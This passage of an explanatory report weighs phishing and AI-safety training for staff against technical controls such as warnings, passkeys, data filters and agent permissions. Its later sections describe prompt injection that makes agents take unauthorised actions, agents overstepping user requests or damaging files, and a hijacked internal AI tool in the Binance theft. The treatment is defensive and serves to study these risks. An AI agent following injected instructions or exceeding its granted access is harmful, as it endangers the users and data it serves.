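If the employer also wants to see whether staff improve over time, it should rotate the emails. This table shows how to do that, using the hospital's most and least successful phishing emails and two random halves of the workforce.

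| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| First half of staff | Holiday policy, 30.8% | Outlook password, 1.8% |
| Second half of staff | Outlook password, 1.8% | Holiday policy, 30.8% |
| Average | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The average stays the same because nobody has learned anything. If everyone became a tenth less likely to click, the December average would be 14.7%. Rotation still needs a control group, since a widely reported attack in November might make everyone more careful. If the first half of the staff talk about the holiday email, the second half may recognise it in December.

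Small employers will struggle to measure small benefits even with a good design. Suppose an employer trains a random 500 of its 1,000 staff, and about 10% of the untrained group click on a typical test email. With one email, the employer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if training cut the click rate by at least five percentage points. With ten emails per person, it could detect a cut of about 2.4 points with the same reliability, allowing for the same people clicking repeatedly. It could still easily miss a benefit the size of the hospital's 1.7 points. Such an employer would do better to rely on large trials elsewhere than on its own trend line.

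Not clicking may only mean that someone missed the email, so it helps to measure the reporting rate too, which counts people who noticed that something was wrong and reported it. At Hydari's university, people who reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Most reports therefore probably come from a small group of alert employees, but they can protect the rest if the security team acts on their reports.

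Reporting rates need a control group as much as click rates do. Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote in an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group. In the full trial, with about three times as many people, 9.9% of those with interactive training and 8.9% of the control group reported the email. That is a relative rise of 11%, and chance could easily explain it. Software that counts only presses of a "report" button will also miss people who ring the help desk.

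The time until the first report may matter even more, because an early warning lets the security team delete an email before most people have read it. In Rozema and Davis's study, 17 emails drew both a report and a click. The first report came before the first click in nine of them, typically by about half an hour, which is how long a security team would have to act before anyone clicked.

The trial doesn't show whether training makes the first report come sooner. The first report came before the first click for 75% of the emails in the group that had only watched videos, 67% in the control group and 29% in the group that had also done exercises. But the control group had only about 24 people per email, of whom about two would have clicked and about two reported, so which came first was largely luck. The first click and the first report also tend to come sooner in a larger group, because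 more people are reading their mail, so an employer should compare groups of the same size.

Any of these measures can improve because staff have become suspicious of everything. The employer should therefore also count false alarms, meaning genuine emails that staff report as phishing. Its security team already has the data, since it has to check every reported email. If 1,000 employees each receive 40 genuine emails a day and report one in every 2,000, the team has 20 false alarms to check. If a course doubles that to 40, the report of a real attack may wait longer in the queue, and the team could lose some of the half hour it gained from an early report.

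## Warnings, reporting buttons and technical limits compared with training

The fair comparison for training is with whatever else the same budget would buy. The lessons at UC San Diego Health prevented 1.7 clicks per hundred emails. An alternative is better value if it prevents more than that at a similar cost, or if its effect lasts without repetition.

### Warnings above suspicious emails

The 15-month trial whose lesson page seemed to backfire also tested warnings. Lain and colleagues showed a randomly chosen third of the 14,733 staff a short banner above every simulated phishing email, telling them to be careful because the email looked suspicious. Another third saw a banner that also listed reasons, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address. The rest saw no banner.

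Each kind of warning covered four of the trial's twelve groups, or about 4,900 people and 39,300 emails. We use these totals to calculate click rates.

| Banner | Clicks | Click rate | Entered a password or enabled macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The short banner prevented about 6.5 clicks per hundred emails, almost four times as many as the hospital's lessons. The banner that also listed the reasons prevented at most a third of a click more per hundred emails, and that difference was not statistically significant.

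The trial probably overstates how well the banners work. The company put them only on test emails, never on genuine messages that its filter rated suspicious, so staff could learn that a banner meant a test. Every test email also carried one, whereas a real filter will flag only some of the phishing it lets through. If it flagged half, the click rate would fall from 10.1% to about 6.9%. It would have to flag roughly a quarter to match the hospital's 1.7-point reduction.

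Staff also had little chance to get used to the banners, since they received only eight test emails in 15 months. People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-scan experiment in which the brain's response to a security warning weakened at the second showing and kept falling with each repeat. It fell more than the response to ordinary software messages did. People who get used to ignoring one warning may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, but their attention recovers after a break.

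Unlike training, which wears off when staff get it too rarely, warnings lose their effect when staff see them too often, so a banner on every email from outside the company may stop working. How quickly this happens is uncertain. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 attempt by Busse and colleagues to repeat an earlier habituation experiment. They did not reproduce the original data, but they had added a payment, which may explain the difference.

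A warning that interrupts people may hold their attention better than one that doesn't. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study of web browsers in which 79% of people turned back when a warning blocked the page, compared with 13% when it appeared beside the content. Some passive warnings can do better than 13%, since the email banners were also easy to ignore and still worked well.

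### A button for reporting

The same company gave about 21,000 staff a reporting button. Of the reports they made of test emails, about 10% arrived within five minutes, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That is too confident if only eight people report it. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one arriving by then is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. A first report within half an hour is likely in either case.

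The trial's 68% accuracy figure also needs care because it seems to count reports of the company's own test emails, which are correct by definition. Test emails made up about three fifths of all reports. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters. The other 18% or so concerned something malicious.

A second automatic filter kept these false alarms manageable by sorting the reports, so only 689 of the 7,191, or about one and a half a day, needed a decision from a person. The reporting rate held up for all 15 months, although regular test emails may have helped by giving staff something to report.

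Lain and colleagues found that people who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. But they compared these people with a group that included everyone who had reported only harmless messages, so a selection effect could explain the result. The trial also doesn't show how many clicks the reporting button prevented, because everyone in it had one.

### Sign-in that a fake page cannot steal

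Many phishing emails aim to steal a password, and an employer can defeat them by replacing passwords with passkeys. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. When an employee registers with a site, their phone or computer creates the pair, keeps the private key and sends the site the public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The employee never types anything that a thief could reuse.

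The device also ties each passkey to the web address of the site that registered it, so a fake page at a slightly misspelled address gets no usable signature, however convincing it looks. The device checks every letter of the address, which students in the quiz studies no longer did reliably five months after their course.

In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys, which are based on the FIDO2 standard, and added some of their own. They concluded that successful attacks need substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". They analysed the technology and did not run a trial on employees, but the protection doesn't depend on employees paying attention.

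Some people will always click on phishing links. Netskope, which sells cloud security, reported in its 2026 threat report that 87 of every 10,000 users click on a real one each month, or about nine people a month in a company of 1,000. In the later Swiss trial, staff who got the most effective reminders still entered about ten passwords per hundred test emails.

Passkeys do nothing against an email that persuades someone to pay a false invoice or open an infected file. They also give little protection if the site still accepts a password as a fallback, because a phishing page can ask for the password instead.

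### Approved AI tools and filters on outgoing text

For AI tools, the closest equivalent of removing the password is to give staff a tool they can use safely. An employer can buy accounts whose contract limits how long the supplier can keep the text and whether it can train models on that text. If our employee pastes the client's ticket into such a tool, the supplier is bound by those terms. The employee still has to use the approved tool, but doesn't have to remember a rule about pasting tickets.

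*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. In the survey, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

Netskope's records of network traffic show a shift towards approved accounts. Within a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%. Companies were buying accounts and tightening their rules at the same time, so the figures don't show which measure caused the shift.

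Netskope's customers have also paid for controls, so they may be better protected than most organisations. According to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through accounts that didn't belong to their employer. Work accounted for 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts in Harmonic Security's analysis of 1.9 million minutes of AI use, according to Lagonsin's *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (2026).

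A data-loss filter checks what staff send and can stop it before it leaves. *TrainShield* (2026) explains that these filters mainly match patterns, and the more advanced ones also use context. In the ticket, a pattern could catch the client's email address and account number, but it would probably miss the passage from the internal report on what went wrong, because that passage is ordinary prose. An employee could then remove the number, send the rest and assume it was safe.

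Netskope found that organisations averaged 223 data-rule violations a month in AI tools, twice as many as a year earlier. The number of prompts rose sixfold over the same period, so violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope suspects that many violations go undetected, since half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI tools. Safer habits or better tools could also explain the fall.

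Blocking whole tools seems to work better. The number of AI apps that Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Nine in ten organisations block at least one app. People can still open a blocked tool on their own phones, where their employer won't have a record of it.

### Warnings inside the chatbot

An employer could instead leave the text alone and warn the employee. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser add-on that flags problems in chatbot conversations, including flattery, invented facts and private information. During two weeks of ordinary use, nearly all 45 participants reported greater awareness of the risks of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to any visible change in their behaviour.

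The warning also comes too late to protect private information, because it appears under the chatbot's reply, after the user has sent the text. To produce it, the add-on sends the conversation to a second AI model, by default from a different company, so a client's data could reach two outside firms.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants who had used a privacy panel inside a chatbot said they had become more careful about what they sent. The panel helps people remove personal data, so it may do more good than a warning that comes too late. However, seven people's comments after a study are weak evidence of what they do at work.

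### What agents may do, and who approves it

AI agents run commands, move files and send messages, so their mistakes can do damage directly. Employers can limit the damage by giving an agent narrow permissions from the start, such as access to one folder or the right to read but not delete. A more common method is the confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

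Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions are probably harmless, but their harmlessness explains why people stop looking. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and rarely gets a reason to change.

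Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation within a session, though testers who got through many prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

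An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and testers working on somebody else's code have less to lose than employees working on their own. Still, the gap is too large for these two factors to explain fully. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built a separate monitor that tracks where each file's data came from. In their tests, it detected 89% of 120 violations. When allowed to block actions, it cut the share of one agent's unsafe actions that went through from 43% to 5%.

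Better approval prompts also help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the same researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

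| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the same scoring as the phishing quizzes, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the first prompt to 1.8 with the last, so people weren't simply refusing more of everything. But only 20 people saw each prompt, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Participants also knew, as in the quizzes, that their only task was to judge requests.

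Setting rules in advance protected people less than deciding on each action. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first wrote their own rules blocked 40%.

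Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81% of the time, so they still had to decide when prompted. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules. Some of that gap arises because people who chose "never" weren't asked. Some of the actions were also ones people might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The "never" rules stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered, which suggests that a limit works best when it doesn't depend on a later decision.

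Users often remove the limits themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases. The study attributes this to prompts that appear too often and give too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, likewise warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

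Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy users may still hear about more problems and also grow tired of seeing more prompts, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives reason to doubt courses that mainly tell staff about risks.

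### When the limits fail

Defenders of training reply that technical limits fail too, and that someone then has to notice. Anthropic's check did miss 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company says the check "does not eliminate risk". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent from doing damage outside it, works only if someone has set it up correctly.

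People also notice phishing emails that filters miss. In the last five months of the 15-month trial, staff at the Swiss company sent 918 reports of real phishing emails that had got past the company's filter. Lain and colleagues searched for similar messages and traced 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails.

This supports the reporting button more than an annual course. The company had introduced the button with an internal news announcement. In Rozema and Davis's trial, trained staff did not report significantly more than untrained staff. People are also much more likely to report a stranger's email than their own mistake. Among staff who fell for a test email and saw no lesson page, only 6% reported it immediately.

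Requiring a person to approve every action as a second line of defence may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers refused only six of these, so adding human approval would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People may be more useful afterwards, when they can see that a file is missing or a message has gone to the wrong client. To trace what happened, they need a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey kept or checked one.

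## Which safe-use habits for AI tools resemble spotting phishing

Even with good technical limits, staff still decide what to type into an AI tool, whether to rely on its output, and whether to tell anyone when something goes wrong. Phishing studies can guide training only for the decisions that resemble judging an email.

Five features of phishing matter for the comparison. Somebody is trying to deceive the recipient, and the email usually contains a visible cue, such as the address behind a link. In a simulation, the recipient learns of a mistake within seconds. The situation comes up many times a day, and software logs what the recipient does. None of the five habits in the table has all of these features.

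| Habit | Deceiver? | Visible cue? | Quick feedback? | Frequent? | Log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting phishing | Yes | Usually | In simulations | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping confidential data out of unapproved tools | No | Yes, the data itself | No | Yes | On work devices only |
| Checking output before relying on it | No | Often none | Rarely | Yes | Seldom |
| Treating documents an AI tool reads as possibly hostile | Yes | Often none | No | Yes, but few documents are hostile | Sometimes, in the agent's record |
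| Giving agents narrow permissions | Usually not | Yes, the list of permissions | No | At set-up, then at each prompt | Yes |
| Reporting mistakes | No | Yes, once someone notices the mistake | Depends on the employer | No | Only of mistakes people report |

### Keeping confidential data out of unapproved tools

An employee who pastes a client's ticket into a chatbot can see the client's name and account number, and nobody is deceiving them, but they are thinking about the reply due within the hour. Some staff in the Swiss trial failed in much the same way. They knew the rules about phishing and still fell for every test email.

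The finding about attention therefore carries over to AI tools. In that trial, a stern email that taught nothing about phishing halved the share of people who entered a password again, so a brief reminder near the moment of pasting may do as much as another course. Training people to be suspicious doesn't carry over, because no stranger is involved. Employees also have a motive to paste the ticket, which saves them twenty minutes, whereas they gain nothing by clicking on a fraudulent link.

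Some people break AI rules on purpose. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who used AI against the force's rules and got round blocked sites with personal accounts, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). A reminder would hardly have helped, because this person was already working around a block.

Estimates of how many people use unapproved tools differ widely. In Deloitte's survey of 25,000 British workers, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of British employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% do so every week.

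Microsoft's figures can't describe the whole British workforce. Only 63% of Deloitte's respondents had used AI at work. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed workers including 1,215 in Britain, 46% of whom used AI tools for any purpose at least a few times a month. That is lower than Microsoft's figure for weekly use of unapproved tools. Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, probably surveyed people who use AI more than most. The wording also matters, because many employers have neither approved nor banned any AI tools. Deloitte's figure may be too low, because it depends on people admitting to something their employer dislikes.

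Seniority doesn't seem to make people more careful. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by the news site Cybernews of more than 1,000 American employees, in which 59% of all respondents and 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools. In government, where data rules tend to be stricter, 27% of professionals reported using unapproved tools (Butler, 2026, *Shadow AI in government*).

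Logs don't depend on staff answering honestly, but the firms that keep them disagree about what counts as sensitive. The security company Cyberhaven found sensitive data in almost 40% of AI interactions, according to Claims Journal. Harmonic Security had found it in 4.4% of prompts. This ninefold gap is too large to come only from differences between their customers. An employer can't use either number as a benchmark, but it could apply one definition to its own logs and compare trained and untrained staff.

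The trend in these logs is also hard to interpret. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports that the security company Zscaler counted 410 million breaches of its customers' data rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, up 99% in a year. If staff also sent about twice as many prompts, the rate of breaches per prompt barely changed.

Zscaler found that Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 38% of the data that staff sent to AI tools, and ChatGPT for 21%. A writing assistant reads text as the employee types, so the employee never has to paste anything in, which is when a careful person might stop. Zscaler calls the tools that "employees use without thinking" the riskiest. For these tools, an employer has to decide in advance which programs the assistant may read.

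Approved AI tools can also expose sensitive data. BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, commissioned a survey of 400 security managers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47% had seen sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Among organisations with an incident, 77% said an approved tool was involved. Staff probably use approved tools more, and managers can see what happens in them, so this doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous. But a course that only tells staff to use the approved tool leaves out a good deal.

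Many people have had no AI training that could wear off or need repeating. Half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey had received no formal guidance or training. In the King's College London survey, 42% of workers said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use AI.

### Checking output before relying on it

Facts invented by an AI tool are harder to spot than phishing emails. A fraudulent email usually has to link to an address other than the real one, but a wrong date in an AI summary of a ticket looks exactly like a correct one, so the employee can catch it only by checking the ticket.

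Among the 837 workers in the King's College London survey who used AI, 30% had found factual errors in AI output they used, and 18% had found made-up sources, quotes or statistics. Yet only 44% said they usually or always checked the output before using it, while 31% sometimes did and 25% rarely or never did. People probably check less often than they report, because they know they ought to.

An international survey from 2025 found much the same. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. According to Euronews (2025), 56% had made mistakes in their work because they used AI without checking the facts.

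Checking AI summaries is a harder habit to keep than spotting phishing because judging an email takes seconds, while checking a summary can use up much of the time the tool saved. Suppose a summary saves an employee 20 minutes, a proper check takes eight, and one summary in 20 contains an error that matters. An employee who checks every summary spends an average of 160 minutes for each error found. Skipping the check is always faster, and the summary is usually right. People approve nearly every permission prompt from a coding agent for the same reason.

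Two phishing findings apply to checking AI output. Staff at UC San Diego Health closed most lesson pages within seconds, probably because security came second to their work, and on a busy day checking output comes second too. Quiz scores are also a poor guide to behavior, since someone who can find an error when asked may not look for one unprompted. The forgetting curves apply less well, because most people who skip the check haven't forgotten that AI tools make mistakes.

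Occasionally the problem is that people don't know how to check an AI tool's output. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had checked one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes. The other side's lawyers exposed the problem when they couldn't find the cases. A minute of training could have prevented the lawyer's mistake by explaining that a check needs an independent source, such as a legal database.

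### Treating documents an AI tool reads as possibly hostile

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI tool reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, so that the tool follows them as if its user had given them. Akamai, which sells web security, warns that instructions on outside web pages can lead agents to take unauthorised actions.

Of the five habits, spotting text hidden in documents to deceive an AI tool sounds most like spotting phishing, because an attacker has written something deceptive. But the attacker is targeting the tool, and employees may never open the document or be able to see the hidden text if they do. They therefore have no equivalent of the address behind a link, which people remembered best from the phishing courses. An employer could still quiz staff on examples with visible signs, but high scores would be little evidence that staff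 could spot attacks without such signs.

Staff can learn which combinations of access an AI agent shouldn't have. An agent that reads mail from strangers shouldn't also be able to open confidential files and send messages, because an instruction hidden in the mail could make it pass those files on. Employees apply this rule when they set up a task, without having to recognise any particular attack. The rule is more like a passkey than a phishing lesson, because its protection doesn't depend on vigilance each time a document arrives.

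The finding about rare events does apply to AI tools, and it is a reason not to rely on staff to inspect documents. Nearly everything an AI assistant reads at work is harmless, so an employee who checks every file for trouble will almost never find any and will soon stop looking.

### Giving agents narrow permissions

Deciding what an AI agent may do usually involves no fraud, and the software explicitly lists the access it requests. The employee usually makes this choice once, at set-up, and the setting then stays in place, so memory matters much less than it does with phishing. A narrow permission protects the company just as well months later, but a broad one granted in a hurry also remains in effect.

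This makes permissions the easiest of the five habits to measure. An employer can count how many agents have access to the whole customer database before and after a course, without staging a test. Software that asks for approval at each step is an exception, because people get used to the requests, as they do to warnings, and approve them without reading them.

A theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how much can depend on a tool's access. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from it in late October 2026. According to the company, they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Cabral (2026) reported in The National that Binance then rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers.

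The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element, because the rest of the attack needed no AI. Landymore (2026) blamed employees' "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code) in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding can't be the whole cause if the hackers also needed a fake interview and a tampered tool.

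Phishing research applies directly to the interview, which was a lure outside email. Training built around simulated emails doesn't prepare an engineer for a friendly recruiter. The AI tool is a different problem, because whoever hijacks it can use the access it already has. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same point about unapproved tools. Individual engineers seldom decide how much an internal tool can access, so a course for all staff would have been aimed at the wrong people.

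### Reporting mistakes

Staff at a large company kept reporting phishing emails throughout a 15-month trial, but reporting may not work as well for AI tools. Phishing reports work because many people get the same email. If 100 people receive an email and each decides independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%, even at 8%, the lowest reporting rate that Lain and colleagues expected.

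When an employee pastes a client's data into the wrong tool, usually only that employee knows. If people report their AI mistakes as rarely as staff in the trial reported phishing emails they had just fallen for, the employer will learn of about six in every hundred mistakes.

Employees may report AI mistakes less often, because doing so also reveals that they used AI. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of employees had hidden their use of AI at work, according to Euronews. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of workers worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. An employment lawyer told Bloomberg that employers often lack evidence when staff use a chatbot on their own phones, so an employee who keeps quiet probably won't be caught.

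A course can tell staff whom to call, which is easy to remember or print next to the phone. But whether they call depends more on what happened to the last person who did. David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends an open dialogue about the tools staff want to use, since organisations can't block them all. His advice is sensible, though it rests on judgement. An employer that invites this dialogue but also dismisses people for using AI should expect few staff to admit to using it.

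### Lessons that staff remember after they have gone out of date

Training can also fail when people remember what they were taught. For years, courses taught people to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar in phishing emails, and some still do. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants worked through nine tips and then took a quiz, where one correct answer was that grammatical or spelling errors are more likely in a phishing email than in a genuine one. That may still be true of phishing as a whole, but people may conclude that a well-written email is safe.

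AI tools now write fluent phishing emails that mention the recipient's own work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 101 participants each received one of four kinds of email. Ordinary phishing emails fooled 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had revised. Personalised emails worked far better than ordinary ones, but with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 20 points, so the study can't show that AI writes them exactly as well as experts do.

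A much larger experiment found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. For each person with information online, small AI models read up to five web pages, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message, for about three cents. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

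| Email | Click rate in the paper | Average among people with information online |
|---|---|---|
| Same email to everyone, written by a person | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Same email to everyone, written by AI | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 24.2% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails with AI almost triples the click rate. But they sent personalised emails only to people with information online, while most recipients of the other emails had none. People with no information online clicked less whichever email they received, perhaps because many of their accounts were inactive, so this comparison overstates the effect of personalisation. The researchers also sent the general emails to about 600 people with information online. Compared with the click rates in these groups (last column), AI personalisation raised clicks by about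 half over the general AI email and doubled them over the one a person wrote. The control groups are small, so both ratios are rough.

The advantage of personalised emails nearly disappeared among people with the most information online, of whom 6.3% clicked on the personalised email and 5 to 6% on the general ones. The models tended to stray from the details when they had a lot to read. This is little reassurance because the models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and attackers now have much better models. The click rate for emails written by those better models may be closer to the 24.2% (24 clicks out of 99) for hand-written emails.

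All the staff had received a warning and links to training material a week before the first email. Many were still vulnerable to a convincing message, but the experiment had no unwarned group, so it doesn't measure the warning's effect. The university's spam filter flagged one of 3,949 emails.

Other familiar cues are weakening. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found AI-written emails based on social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails. Among 35 of the AI-written emails, better personalisation went with less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). In the German experiment, people who had received personalised emails reported little pressure to click, though only 19 people completed the survey. Courses that warn staff about urgency would not have helped them much.

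Checking the sender can fail too. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails sent from a large organisation's own addresses, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. Some of the 34 people who later answered a questionnaire had entered their data despite knowing the usual signs of phishing, partly because they trusted internal mail.

The advice to check where a link leads has held up better than the advice on spelling. However well an AI tool writes, a fake login page still has to sit at an address that the real organisation doesn't own. Students in the online course also remembered this rule almost perfectly after five months. A course that dropped the advice on spelling and kept the advice on addresses would be shorter, and would still teach the rule that works and that people remember.

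Rules for AI tools can go out of date faster because the tools themselves change. "Don't paste client data into the chatbot" made sense when employees had to paste the data themselves. An agent with access to the support mailbox fetches the ticket itself, so an employee can follow the rule while the client's data still goes to the same supplier. "Read the answer before you use it" works only if nothing happens until somebody uses the answer, but an agent may already have sent it to the client. Starting again after a bad answer is harmless in a chatbot, but restarting an agent's task might issue the same refund twice.

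A yearly quiz on chatbot rules wouldn't show that the rules had gone out of date. Staff who remembered every rule would score full marks, and the employer would record a retained gain of 100% even though the lesson no longer covered the risk. Repeating the course on schedule would only reinforce the outdated rules. Forgetting is gradual, so an employer can schedule refresher training to counter it, but a rule can go out of date on the day the IT department switches on a new feature.

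## Trials of training people to use AI tools safely

Phishing research can only suggest how training on AI tools might fade. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran a handful of trials that taught people about AI tools and then observed how they used them. In some, a lesson of a few minutes or hours changed what people did. But no trial waited more than two days before its final test, and none measured whether employees used AI tools more safely at work. Employers therefore have no direct evidence that the effects of an AI course last even a month.

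### Judging whether an answer is right

A lesson can make people more sceptical of a chatbot without making them better at judging it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction. Immediately afterwards, all the students worked on eight maths puzzles and decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answer to each. Half of those answers were wrong.

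| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the rise in rejected right answers is statistically significant. On average, the trained students made 3.4 bad decisions out of eight, and the untrained students made 3.0. If we score the decisions as in the phishing quizzes, counting an accepted right answer as a hit and an accepted wrong one as a false alarm, the group averages give a d′ of about 0.4 with the lesson and 0.7 without it.

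With so few students, the lesson's true effect on how often they accepted wrong answers could be anything from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the trial may have missed a real benefit. But Puppart and Aru also dropped five students from the trained group who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. Removing these careless readers should have made the lesson look better than it was.

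Twenty hours of teaching doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a random half of the doctors.

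The doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points there. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost just as many points, or more.

Practice seems to work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot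 needed.

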